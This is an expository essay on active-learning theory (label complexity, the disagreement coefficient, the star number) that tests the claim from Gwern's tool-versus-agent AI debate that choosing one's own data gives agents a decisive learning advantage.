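# Active versus passive learning, and whether choosing its own data gives an AI agent a decisive advantage

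## The claim about agents and the terms needed to test it

Active and passive learning are two ways for a computer program to learn from examples. A passive learner has no say over its examples, which someone drew at random or recorded in advance. An active learner chooses, one query at a time, which examples a person or an experiment should label. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have for decades compared the two by how much data each needs to reach the same accuracy, and the result varies enormously from problem to problem.

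The comparison also bears on a dispute over whether developers can get most of the benefits of advanced AI from systems that only answer questions, as some people hope. If systems that choose their own data and actions learn far better, developers who build only question-answering systems will lose to competitors who build agents.

### Tool AI and the reply to it

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool that calculates which action would best serve a goal and displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route. People would then act on it themselves. An agent AI makes the same calculation and then carries out the action, which Karnofsky thought was much more dangerous.

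In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replied that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. The economic reason is that users want results, not advice, and a human who must approve every step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. The other reason is that an algorithm that has learned to choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, which outside resources to consult and even how to design its successor, so an agent should end up more intelligent than a tool as well as more useful.

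Either argument could hold without the other. A trading firm gains speed by removing a human approver even if its agent learns no faster than a tool would. A drug company that leaves every decision about patients to doctors could still lose to a rival if its tool, trained on whatever data already existed, proposed worse compounds. The economic argument is more familiar, but learning theory can test the learning argument, or at least the part about choosing data.

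Gwern argues that choosing data should help because most data points are already easy to predict, so more of them add almost nothing. For the size of the gain, the essay relies on *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010). On a toy problem, the number of labels needed to bring the error down to ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). In a Bayesian setting it falls from d/ε to d log(1/ε), where d measures how rich the set of possible rules is. Both gains are exponential. For an error of one in a million, and ignoring constants, the toy problem takes about twenty labels instead of a million.

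Settles attaches conditions to both figures. The toy problem is to find a single cut-off on a line when every label is correct. The Bayesian result comes from a 1997 analysis by Freund and colleagues, which assumes, roughly, that the true rule is drawn from a probability distribution known in advance. Their learner also has to look at about d/ε unlabelled examples, so it reduces only the number of labels. Settles also reports that linear rules again need about 1/ε labels in the worst case, which is no improvement.

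Gwern is more cautious about data than the essay's headline suggests. Gwern concedes near the end that the sample efficiency of agents "can be better or worse", because a system with more choices to make uses up data learning to make them. Gwern is more confident that agents will perform better in the limit, by a margin that probably widens as computing and data sets grow.

### Four premises

The essay does not lay out the learning argument step by step. To get from the value of choosing data to the defeat of tools in competition, it needs something like the following:

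1. An agent can do whatever a tool can, and more.
2. Choosing data greatly reduces the amount of data needed.
3. Only an agent can do the choosing.
4. Data is scarce enough that the saving decides who wins.

Gwern supports premise 1 with what the essay calls a trivial proof, that an agent which refrains from acting is a tool. Even if the proof is sound, it shows only that agents do no worse than tools, which would be true if their advantage were one percent. The case for a large advantage has to come from premise 2, which is a claim about quantities.

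Premise 3 is easy to miss because the word "active" suggests an agent, but an active learner in the technical sense may be just a loop that ranks unlabelled examples and passes the top one to a person. Karnofsky had allowed for a similar tool, which takes its data as fixed but can report that more data would help and explain why, so that people can decide whether to collect it. If such a tool provides the full benefit of choosing data, then even an exponential benefit is no reason to build agents.

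As for premise 4, some labels cost nothing to collect. Settles's own example is the spam flag, which people add to unwanted mail for their own reasons. A company that already has a billion such flags gains little from a method that could learn from a thousand.

### The terms, with a spam filter as the example

Suppose a developer wants a filter that sorts incoming messages into spam and not spam. The user supplies labels by marking messages. The developer decides in advance which class of rules the filter must choose from. In the simplest class, every message already has a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and each rule flags all messages that score above a certain cut-off. In a richer class, each rule gives a weight to each of 100 words and flags a message when the weighted total of its word counts is above zero.

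A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new message from the same stream. The *best-in-class error*, ν, is the error of the best rule in the class. It is zero if some rule in the class labels every message correctly (the noiseless case), and above zero if users disagree about what counts as spam or if no rule in the class fits. The *target error*, ε, is how much the learned rule's error may exceed ν. With ν at 5% and ε at 1%, the developer accepts a filter that mislabels up to 6% of messages.

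*Label complexity* is the number of labels needed to reach the target error with a stated probability. The probability enters because any learner can be unlucky in the messages it happens to see. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define it as the smallest number n for which some learning algorithm, after at most n labels, returns a rule ĥ with

P( error(ĥ) − ν > ε ) ≤ δ,

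where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The algorithm has to manage this for every distribution of messages and labels under consideration. So the definition describes the worst case, and one awkward distribution is enough to make the number large. Many of the disagreements over how much active learning helps come down to which distributions a theorem admits.

The *version space* is the set of rules consistent with all the labels seen so far. If the user of the cut-off filter has marked a message scoring 30 as not spam and one scoring 70 as spam, the version space holds the cut-offs between 30 and 70. Asking about a message that scores 20 would rule out none of them, since they all let it through. Some would let through a message that scores 50 and others would not, so its label would narrow the version space. A passive learner gets labels for both kinds of message.

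The *VC dimension*, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. A cut-off can flag or pass any single message, but no cut-off can flag a message that scores 40 and pass one that scores 60, so d is 1. For the filter with 100 word weights, d is 100. The VC dimension matters because when a class can label a set of points in every possible way, knowing some of the labels doesn't help determine the others.

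### What passive learning needs

Without noise, a passive learner needs about d/ε labels. A rule with error above ε misclassifies each random message with probability above ε, so the learner needs roughly 1/ε labelled messages before it can expect to see a mistake and reject the rule. A richer class contains more bad rules to reject, which is why the factor d appears. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) gives a standard version of the bound for linear rules like the word-weight filter: if the learner sees on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε correctly labelled random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule that fits them all has error at most ε. The extra log(1/ε) factor arises because the learner may pick any rule that fits the examples.

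Noise raises the bill. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, start from a known lower bound on passive learning: after m labels, a learner facing the worst distribution must expect an error above ν by about

√(νd/m) + d/m,

leaving out constants and the dependence on δ. They credit earlier work by Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy with showing that learners can match this bound when ν is larger than d/m. Setting the expression equal to ε and solving for m gives about dν/ε² + d/ε labels. The term dν/ε² takes over once ν is larger than ε, which is the usual situation when a developer wants to get close to the best available rule on messy data.

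The square in dν/ε² comes from random fluctuation. Suppose two filters both misclassify about a fraction ν of messages, but one has an error rate lower by ε. Over m messages, the better filter makes about εm fewer mistakes, but chance shifts the counts by about √(νm). The difference is detectable only when m exceeds roughly ν/ε².

For the filter with 100 word weights, the formulas give these orders of magnitude:

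| Target error ε | Passive, no noise: d/ε | Passive, ν = 5%: dν/ε² | Exponential gain, no noise: d log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 50,000 | about 660 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 5,000,000 | about 1,000 |

To meet a target ten times stricter, a passive learner needs ten times as many labels without noise and a hundred times as many with it. The last column gives the number of labels active learning would need if it achieved the full gain that Gwern takes from Settles. It should be compared with the noiseless column, because the results behind it assume that every label is correct. Those results do not show how many labels active learning saves when ν is 5%.

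### Three powers behind the word "choose"

Gwern's essay moves freely between several kinds of choice, and the theorems do not carry over from one to another.

Picking from a pool is the weakest of them and the one theorists have studied most. The learner sees the whole unlabelled collection and asks about one example at a time, using earlier answers to choose the next. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, gives the example of a web crawler that quickly gathers millions of pages, though a person still has to read each page to say whether it is news. The spam filter would pick from an archive of mail in the same way. Settles also describes a variant in which examples arrive one by one and the learner must either ask about each or discard it.

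A learner may instead make up its own example and request a label for it, which is called a membership query. The filter could compose a message that nobody ever sent and request its label. This is at least as strong as picking from a pool, since the learner could always compose a message that already exists. It can also be far stronger. Sharma constructs distributions on which a learner confined to a pool needs on the order of 1/ε labels, however much unlabelled data it has, while a learner that makes up its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε).

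Choosing which data to label is different from acting in ways that change what data comes next. A spam filter that moves messages to a junk folder affects which messages the user reads and therefore which ones the user marks. If spammers notice, they rewrite their mail, which changes the messages the filter receives. Gwern's example is a robot arm learning to grip. A data set of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so the arm has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again. Zhu's dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), treats the two subjects separately, with one part on choosing which points to label and others on choosing which actions to take.

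The standard theory of label complexity assumes that examples keep coming from the same source whatever the learner asks. A proof that selecting from a pool gives an exponential gain, or no gain, therefore doesn't directly establish whether a robot arm would benefit from acting. The distinction between asking and acting also matters for premise 3. A learner that picks or makes up a question is making a request, which a person can answer or ignore, but actions have effects before anyone has approved them, which is what worried Karnofsky about agents.

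### What the counts leave out

Label complexity counts only labels. Hanneke and Yang explicitly assume an unlimited supply of unlabelled examples, because such data is cheap and plentiful in many applications. This assumption sometimes hides most of the data the learner needs. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves that for linear rules in general, choosing examples from a pool gives no real advantage unless the learner has access to exponentially many unlabelled examples. Sharma therefore counts labels separately from the unlabelled examples that the learner inspects.

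Sharma's bounds also don't account for running time, and Settles remarked in 2010 that most of the positive theorems about active learning relied on algorithms too slow or too specialised to use. Gwern grants that training an agent can take much more computing than training a tool. A developer who spends more on processors than on labels may save nothing by using more computing to reduce the number of labels needed.

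Counting labels also treats all queries as equal, though they vary widely in the work they require. Settles cites an estimate that marking the individual sounds in recorded speech takes up to 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for a single minute. The queries that an active learner prefers may also take longer to answer, because a borderline message is harder for a person to judge than an obvious one. When the learner acts instead of asking, its actions have consequences that the count leaves out. If a filter lets a suspected phishing message through to find out whether the user will flag it, that counts as one label, even though the user may lose a bank account to the scam.

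## How choosing labels can save exponentially many

We can count by hand how many labels the cut-off filter needs, which shows where the saving comes from. Suppose the messages' suspicion scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true cut-off is an unknown score t, and every label is correct. A filter whose cut-off is 0.001 away from t then mislabels one message in a thousand.

### Five hundred labels or nine

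A passive learner receives labels for n random messages. Only two of them matter, the highest-scoring message marked as fine and the lowest-scoring one marked as spam, because t must lie between them. The learner places its cut-off midway between the two, so its error is half the difference between their distances from t. Each distance follows an exponential distribution with mean about 1/n, and so does the size of their difference, so the average error is about 1/(2n). An average error of 0.001 therefore takes about 500 labels. The chance of an error above ε is about e^(−2nε), so being 95% sure of an error no greater than 0.001 takes about 1,500.

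Suppose the learner instead gets the same 500 messages without labels. It sorts them by score and asks about the middle one. If the user marks it as spam, every higher-scoring message must be spam too, so one answer labels about half the messages. The learner then asks about the middle of what remains. The cut-off can fall in any of 501 places, and each answer halves the number of places left. Since 2⁹ is 512, nine answers are always enough. The learner ends up with the same labels and the same filter as the passive learner.

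| Target error | Random labels, on average | Labels with bisection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 50 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 9 | 56 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 13 | 385 |
| 0.0001% | 500,000 | 19 | 26,000 |

Each time the target error rate becomes ten times smaller, the active learner needs only three or four more labels. At a target of 10%, the difference between active and passive learning hardly matters, so an exponential gain is very useful only to someone who needs high accuracy.

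### At most one bit per answer

Most of the passive learner's labels are wasted. By the time it receives the 500th, the gap around t is so narrow that a random message has only a 0.4% chance of falling inside it. If the message falls outside, the learner could have worked out the label for itself. Adding up each message's chance of falling inside the gap shows that, on average, only about 12 of the 500 labels narrow the version space.

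No other way of choosing questions can beat bisection in the worst case. An answer of "spam" or "not spam" carries at most one bit of information, so q answers can come out in at most 2^q ways and lead the learner to at most 2^q different rules. In *Active learning*, Tosh represents a questioning strategy as a tree that branches at each answer and ends in rules. If a class contains N rules so different that no single output would be accurate enough for two of them, the learner needs at least log₂ N answers in the worst case. At a target error of 0.001, there are about 500 such cut-offs, spaced 0.002 apart, so the learner needs at least log₂ 500 answers, which rounds up to nine.

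The same count explains the formula d log(1/ε) for richer classes. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* uses the fact that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about (1/ε)^d rules are enough to approximate every rule in a class of VC dimension d. If a learner could always find a question that split the remaining rules in half, it would need about the logarithm of that number of labels, or d log(1/ε), for any class.

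Often there is no such question. Dasgupta measures how good the available questions are by considering pairs of surviving rules that differ on more than a fraction ε of the data, since the learner still has to separate these. A question has splitting value ρ if either answer is sure to eliminate at least a fraction ρ of the pairs. The learner then needs at least 1/ρ labels, and about d/ρ are enough, again up to logarithmic factors. For cut-offs, ρ is one half. In the worst case, ρ falls to about ε, so d/ρ becomes about d/ε, the same as for a passive learner.

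### Asking only where the surviving rules disagree

Finding the middle of the version space is easy on a line, but much harder with 100 word weights. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, proposed a method that does not look for the middle at all. Researchers now call it CAL, after their initials:

1. Draw an unlabelled example at random.
2. Check whether any two surviving rules would label it differently.
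3. If so, request the label and discard every rule that gets it wrong.
4. If the surviving rules all agree, record their label without asking anyone.
5. Repeat with the next example.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) sums up the principle as "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained." When some rule in the class is perfect, it always stays in the version space, so the labels recorded in step 4 are correct. CAL therefore finishes with the same labelled sample as a passive learner that saw the same examples, and it never requests more labels. On the 500 messages, it requests labels only for the 12 or so that narrow the version space. This is slightly more than the nine that bisection needs, because a random message from the gap rarely falls in the middle.

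Hanneke emphasises that the steps apply to any type of classifier, not just lines or cut-offs. How many labels they save depends on how quickly the surviving rules' region of disagreement shrinks as those rules improve.

The *disagreement coefficient*, θ, measures this. Take the true rule h* and gather every rule that differs from it on at most a fraction r of the data; call this set B(h*, r). Let DIS(B(h*, r)) be the set of examples on which at least two of the gathered rules disagree. Then

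θ = the largest value, over all r, of P( DIS(B(h*, r)) ) / r.

Sharma considers only values of r above the target error, which allows θ to grow as the target becomes stricter. For the cut-off filter, the rules within r of the truth have cut-offs between t − r and t + r. They disagree on a stretch of length 2r, so θ is 2.

*Binary Classification* (Jamieson, Cano and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof that a small θ leads to an exponential gain. Suppose the class has N rules, and the worst rule still consistent with the labels has error R. All the remaining rules are then within R of the true rule, so the region where they disagree contains at most θR of the data. The learner requests 2θ ln(N/δ) labels for random examples from that region. By the ordinary bound for passive learning, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that is still consistent errs on at most 1/(2θ) of the region.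 It makes no errors outside the region, so its total error is at most θR × 1/(2θ) = R/2.

Each batch of labels thus halves the error, and log₂(1/ε) batches reach the target. For a class of VC dimension d, Tosh derives a total of roughly

θ × d × log(1/ε)

labels, compared with at least about d/ε for passive learning.

These bounds show how the number of labels grows, but they predict the actual number poorly. For 1,000 evenly spaced cut-offs, a target error of 0.1% and a 5% chance of failure, the active learning proof by Jamieson and colleagues uses ten batches of about 49 labels, or 490 in all. Their bound for passive learning is 9,900. Both figures are far above the averages of 12 and 500, and they understate the ratio between the two methods, giving about 20 instead of about 42.

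The coefficient θ also depends on which rule is true. Suppose a filter flags messages whose scores fall in a band of width w, instead of everything above a cut-off. Tosh gives θ as 1/w or 4, whichever is larger. If the band covers a quarter of all messages, θ is 4. If it covers one in a thousand, θ is 1,000, and the bound no longer guarantees any saving at a target error of 0.1%.

### Linear rules through the origin

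The filter with 100 word weights represents each message as a point in 100 dimensions, and its rule is a flat boundary through the origin with spam on one side. Theorists have studied rules of this kind most closely for data spread uniformly over a sphere, where the geometry is simple.

Two boundaries separated by a small angle α disagree on a fraction α/π of the sphere. But a boundary can tilt by α in many directions, and the tilted boundaries together disagree with the true one on a whole belt around it. In d dimensions, most of the sphere's surface lies within about 1/√d of any such boundary, so the belt contains about a fraction α√d of the data. Dividing that fraction by α/π gives a coefficient proportional to √d, which Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* bounds by π√d.

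CAL's bound is therefore about d√d log(1/ε). With 100 weights, and ignoring constants, that is about 6,600 labels at a target error of 1%, compared with 10,000 for passive learning. At 0.1%, it is 10,000 compared with 100,000. The gain is exponential in 1/ε, but the extra factor of √d cancels most of it at 1% error.

Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, remove the extra factor by ignoring most of the belt. In each round, their learner fits a boundary to all the labels so far, then requests about d more labels for examples in a narrow band around that boundary. It halves the band's width after every round.

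The band can be about √d times narrower than the belt. The surviving rules as a group disagree throughout the belt, but each one disagrees with the fitted boundary almost entirely inside the band, so ignoring the rest of the belt adds little to the error of whichever rule the learner chooses. Inside the band, the learner only has to bring the error below a fixed fraction, which takes about d labels however small ε is. Doing so halves the overall error, so log(1/ε) rounds use about d log(1/ε) labels in total.

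Balcan and Long prove that no active learner can do better than this by more than a constant factor, and that every passive learner needs at least about d/ε labels. Their method runs in polynomial time and inspects about d/ε unlabelled examples, no more than the number of labelled examples a passive learner would need. It works for any log-concave distribution, including the bell-shaped Gaussian and the uniform distribution over any convex shape. Real word counts are not distributed this way, since most words are absent from most messages.

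A learner also has to make good use of the labels it chooses. *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning* (Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni, 2009) studies the Perceptron, a method that adjusts its weights after each mistake. With its usual adjustment, the Perceptron needs at least on the order of 1/ε² labels, even if it chooses them. With a modified adjustment and a rule for picking examples near the boundary, about d log(1/ε) labels are enough when the data are spread uniformly over a sphere.

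### What the gain requires

All these results assume that some rule in the class fits the data perfectly and that every label is correct, so the learner can permanently discard a rule after one contradiction. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford point out in *Agnostic Active Learning* (2006) that this makes bisection brittle. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.9 and the user wrongly marks the first message, which scores 0.5, as spam. The learner never asks about messages scoring above 0.5 again. Even if every later answer is correct, its cut-off only moves up towards 0.5, and the finished filter mislabels about 40% of messages. If no cut-off fits the user's preferences exactly, correct labels can mislead the learner in the same way.

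The learner also needs enough unlabelled data to include examples that split the rules well. Dasgupta constructs a case in which only a tiny fraction τ of the data does so. With far more than 1/τ unlabelled examples, the learner finds some of these and needs only about log(1/ε) labels. With fewer, it needs about 1/ε labels, as a passive learner would.

Even with plenty of data, the surviving rules may disagree nearly everywhere. Cohn and colleagues expected this with large neural networks, where the region of disagreement can cover almost all the data until the network has learned the task. They tested the idea on small networks. They could not track every network consistent with the labels, so they trained two, one biased towards answering "yes" as rarely as possible and the other as often as possible, and requested labels where the two disagreed.

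On an artificial task with 25 inputs, each added label cut the error by about 2% of its current value, close to the exponential curve that theory predicts, until the error reached 1.5%. On a more realistic task, judging whether an electrical power system was secure, the learner chose 2,000 of its 2,500 labels in a single batch. Its error was 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 random labels. That improvement is far from exponential, but the test was weak because a single batch gives the learner little chance to adapt.

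### The cost of finding good questions

CAL has to check whether any surviving rules disagree about each unlabelled example. Tosh describes how to do this without listing the rules. The learner adds the example to its data as spam and tries to fit a rule, then does the same with the example as not spam. If both attempts succeed, surviving rules disagree about the example, so the learner requests its label. For 100 word weights and a target error of 0.1%, the learner would inspect on the order of 100,000 messages and so fit up to 200,000 rules. That is feasible for linear rules, but training a large neural network twice per example would usually cost more than the label.

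CAL can also waste labels, because it treats every disagreement alike. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an example, described here with 1,024 numbered rules. Each rule flags a different one of 1,024 examples, and its labels on ten further examples spell out its number in binary. Asking for the labels of those ten identifies the correct rule. But the rules disagree on all 1,034 examples, so CAL, which draws at random, asks for about a hundred labels before it reaches one of the ten.

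A greedy learner avoids this by always asking about the example that splits the surviving rules most evenly. Suppose some method can always identify the true rule among N candidates with m questions. Then at least roughly 1/m of the surviving rules must be in the minority on some example. Otherwise, m answers that all agreed with the majority would leave most of the rules in place, and the method could not tell them apart. So each greedy question removes at least about 1/m of the surviving rules, and only one rule is left after about m log N questions.

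Dasgupta proved this for perfect labels in 2004. Price and Zhou extend it to classes in which even the best rule makes some errors, provided the target error is at least a constant multiple of the best rule's error. Their algorithm reduces the weight of a rule that gets a label wrong instead of discarding it. It also spreads its questions over several examples that divide the rules well, so that a few bad labels cannot ruin the search.

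The log N factor can be significant. With a million rules, log₂ N is about 20, so the guarantee allows about 20 times as many labels as the best possible strategy. Price and Zhou prove that improving on this factor by more than a constant factor is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do so for every problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof shows that choosing the fewest questions is at least as hard as the well-known problem of covering a collection of items with the fewest sets.

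So there can be an excellent sequence of questions that no practical learner can find. Even for the greedy guarantee, the running time of Price and Zhou's algorithm grows with the number of rules, and a filter with 100 weights and only ten possible values for each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible rules. Price and Zhou also assume that the learner knows the full distribution of unlabelled data and can ask about any point in it.

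### Decision trees

*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to decision trees, which are common in practice. A decision tree is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, such as the number of links in a message, until it assigns a label. The paper gives the first explicit bound on the disagreement coefficient of decision trees. For n data points and trees at most h tests deep, the coefficient is at most on the order of (ln n)^h.

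They combine this with a new algorithm that finds a tree whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best tree. For a fixed depth and number of features, the number of labels it needs grows only as a power of ln n, but also as 1/ε². Unlike CAL, the algorithm works even when no perfect tree exists.

The bound assumes that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and that the data fill a regular grid of whole-number values. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that it fails if either assumption is dropped. A tree that can test the number of links twice can flag messages with exactly three links and no others. There is a similar tree for every other number, and each differs from a tree that flags nothing on only a thin slice of the data. Together the slices cover nearly all the data, so with k features the coefficient is at least on the order of n^(1/k). If the data lie along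 a diagonal instead of filling a grid, a tree can single out any one point, and the coefficient rises to the order of n.

Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee implies a saving only for very large data sets. Its bound on the number of labels includes a factor of (ln n)^(2h+2). For trees two tests deep and a million examples, that factor alone is about seven million, while labeling every example would take only a million labels. The factor drops below n only above about 24 million examples, and the other factors in the bound mean that a saving requires even more.

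## Problems where choosing labels saves nothing

Choosing which labels to request does not always produce an exponential gain, even when every label is correct and one of the candidate rules is perfect. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 messages is a phishing attempt, and the learner has no prior reason to suspect any message more than the others. It has 1,000 candidate rules, each of which flags a different message, and it can ask about the messages in any order.

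### One phishing message among 1,000

Each "no" rules out only one message. Whatever order the learner picks, the phishing message is equally likely to be anywhere in it, so the learner needs about 500 questions on average, as many as a person checking the pool in random order.

Telling 1,000 rules apart takes about ten bits, so ten yes-or-no questions are enough only if each answer carries a full bit, which requires "yes" and "no" to be equally likely. Here the first answer is "no" with probability 99.9%, so it carries only about 0.011 bits on average. The learner could finish in ten questions if it could ask about groups of messages, such as whether the phishing message is among the first 500, but a learner that picks from a pool can only ask about one message at a time.

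Choosing which messages to label doesn't help here, because the learner can't tell which message is phishing until it asks for the label. Gwern expected a large gain from choosing because most data points are easy to predict. That is also true here, since a learner that always guesses "not phishing" is right about 999 messages out of 1,000.

The example is hard only for a learner that needs high accuracy. A filter that flags nothing has an error of 0.1%, so a developer with a target error of 1% needs no labels. For a target just below 0.1%, the learner has to find the phishing message, which takes on the order of 1/ε labels. Whether the last 0.1% matters depends on the use, and it matters for a phishing filter because the filter's purpose is to catch phishing.

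### Bands of suspicion scores

In 2005 Dasgupta found the same difficulty in a very simple class of rules, filters that flag messages whose scores fall within a band. The scores can be divided into about 1/ε bands, each holding slightly more than a fraction ε of the messages. If the true rule flags the messages in one of these bands, asking about a message in one band reveals nothing about the others, so the learner is again looking for one item among 1/ε. To identify the band with probability one half, it has to ask about messages in roughly half the bands, however much unlabelled data it has.

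Dasgupta pictures the rules as a star, with the rule that flags nothing at the centre and each single-band rule at the end of a spoke. Each query "only cuts off one spoke". Cut-off rules instead lie along a line, so a query in the middle removes half of them.

The same class also contains easy targets. If the true band covers a fraction r of the messages, the learner needs about 1/r random labels to find one message inside it, and can then locate the two edges by bisection. In a pool of 10,000 messages, a band that covers 10% of them takes about ten labels to find and at most 28 more to measure. A band that covers 0.1% takes about 900 to find and still at most 28 more to measure, so nearly all the labels needed to learn a narrow band go to finding the first example.

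### The star number

Hanneke and Yang turned Dasgupta's picture into a number that can be calculated for any class of rules. The *star number*, s, is the largest number of distinct points x₁, …, xₛ for which the class contains a central rule h₀ and further rules h₁, …, hₛ such that

among the points x₁, …, xₛ, rule hᵢ disagrees with h₀ on xᵢ and on no other.

If there is no largest number, s is infinite.

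For cut-offs, s is 2. If there is one message on each side of the cut-off, moving the cut-off past either message changes only that message's label. With three messages, at least two are on the same side, and moving the cut-off past the farther one also changes the label of the nearer one.

For bands, the star number s is infinite. The central rule flags no messages, and however many messages there are and however close together their scores, a narrow enough band flags any one of them alone. Requiring every band to have width at least w makes s finite, because a band centred on one message then also flags any neighbour within w/2. About 2/w messages can be spaced far enough apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Hanneke and Yang prove that s is at least 2/w rounded down, and at most two more than that.

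| Class of rules | VC dimension | Star number | Worst-case growth in labels, active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on one score | 1 | 2 | log(1/ε) |
| Bands at least 0.1 wide | 2 | 20 to 22 | log(1/ε) |
| Bands of any width | 2 | infinite | 1/ε |
| Straight lines in a plane | 3 | infinite | 1/ε |
| Rectangles in a plane | 4 | infinite | 1/ε |

The VC dimension, which governs passive learning, is small in every row and doesn't predict which classes benefit from active learning.

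For a class with infinitely many rules and no noise, Hanneke and Yang prove that the worst-case label complexity, up to constant factors, is at least

max{ min(s, 1/ε), d, log(1/ε) }

and at most

min{ s, d/ε, sd/log s } × log(1/ε).

The number of labels eventually grows only with log(1/ε) if the star number s is finite, but at least as fast as 1/ε, as in passive learning, if s is infinite. Active learning therefore improves on the passive rate in the worst case exactly when s is finite. Most of the classes that learning theorists care about appear to have an infinite star number.

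Even when the star number s is finite, the lower bound is still 1/ε as long as the target error ε is above 1/s. For a class with a star number of a million, active learning therefore guarantees no better rate than passive learning until the target error is below one in a million.

For linear rules and boxes in many dimensions, active learning needs as many labels as the d/ε that passive learning needs, apart from logarithmic factors, even though the lower bound of 1/ε is smaller by a factor of d. Given enough features, both classes can flag any d messages from an arbitrarily long list. The pool can then contain d phishing messages hidden among about d/ε others, and the learner has to find most of them.

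Hanneke and Yang also prove that the star number s equals the largest disagreement coefficient θ that any distribution of data can produce. For cut-offs, θ was 2 and so is s. For bands, θ grew without limit as the band became narrower, so s is infinite. A large θ shows only that the guarantee for CAL is weak, and another method might do better, but an infinite star number means that every method that picks from a pool fails on some distribution.

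### From bands to straight lines

A filter with two features can represent each message as a point in a plane and separate spam from the rest with a straight line. This includes the 1,000-message problem, even though it seems a natural extension of the cut-off. If the messages lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes this as bending the line of scores into a convex curve, so that a straight line can cut off each one-message band. The curve has to be convex because a line cannot isolate a point that has others on all sides.

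Knowing the line's approximate direction doesn't help. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* that the argument works for any distinct points on the circle. If all 1,000 lie on a short arc, the lines that each isolate one point run in almost the same direction, and the learner still has to ask about every message in the worst case.

Choosing labels does help if the learner knows that the line has one of a short list of D exact directions. Black and colleagues prove that on the order of D + log n labels are then enough for n points, however the points are arranged. Their algorithm runs the bisections for all directions at once, and each small batch of labels either eliminates a direction or removes a constant fraction of the points. A rule that applies a cut-off to just one of 100 features has 100 possible directions, so a million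 messages would need about 120 labels, ignoring constants, compared with about 2,000 for a separate bisection on each feature. The saving disappears again for decision trees that test two features in sequence when the data lie along a diagonal.

These results are consistent with the exponential gain for linear rules through the origin, because that gain relied on the data as well as the rules. When messages are spread evenly over a sphere, every boundary through the centre puts half of them on each side, so neither class is rare. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) gives a theorem that in three or more dimensions, there is a distribution for which every active learner needs at least 1/ε labels, even for boundaries through the origin.

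Dasgupta shows how this can happen by lifting the circle of messages one unit above the origin. A plane through the origin can then cut the circle along any line, including one that separates a single message from the rest. Requiring the boundary to pass through the origin therefore does not prevent this if the data lie to one side of the origin.

A few extreme messages can have the same effect. Sharma considers data that average exactly to the origin but may have heavy tails. Rare, very distant points can pull the average away from the bulk of the data, leaving the bulk off-centre. Sharma finds exactly how heavy the tails must be for this to ruin the gain for a learner whose supply of unlabelled data is fixed in advance. With tails just heavier than that, the number of labels grows as (1/ε)^((n−2)/n) in n dimensions. The exponent is one third in three dimensions and 0.98 in a hundred, where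 the gain almost disappears. With still heavier tails, the exponent is 1.

### Gaussian data in many dimensions

The Gaussian distribution avoids the problems caused by circles and heavy tails, and active learning achieves the full exponential gain for linear boundaries through its centre. But a general linear rule can also have its boundary away from the centre, so that it flags only a small fraction p of the messages.

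Finding the first flagged message takes about 1/p labels, and describing the boundary accurately takes about d log(1/ε). Earlier work had left open whether a learner with a pool of reasonable size could manage with roughly the sum of the two, paying for the search only once. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma proved that it cannot. With a pool of m examples, some rule defeats any learner that asks for fewer than about

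d / (p log m)

labels, leaving out further logarithmic factors. With probability at least two thirds, that learner's error is more than p/2. Setting p slightly above ε gives about d/(ε log m), compared with about d/ε for passive learning. The pool therefore reduces the number of labels only by a factor of log m, and a large reduction requires a pool exponential in d. With 100 features, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ messages.

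The bound follows from the geometry of high-dimensional data. Two random Gaussian points lie almost at right angles to each other, as seen from the centre. A message that the true rule flags therefore has hardly any similar messages in the pool, and finding it helps little in finding the next flagged one.

Suppose the rule flags 1% of messages and the learner has found one of them. From a pool of a million, it next asks about the message that points most strongly in the same direction. The chance that the rule flags this message too is roughly 14% with 100 features, but only about 1.4% with 10,000, which is hardly better than a random pick. The learner must find about d flagged messages before it can average them to get a good estimate of where the rest lie.

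Diakonikolas and colleagues turn this into a proof by showing that a learned rule would help find the messages that the true rule flags. If a learner had a rule with error p/2, the true rule would also flag at least half the messages that this rule flagged. The learner could then collect d messages that the true rule flags with about d more questions. So if collecting them takes many questions, learning must too.

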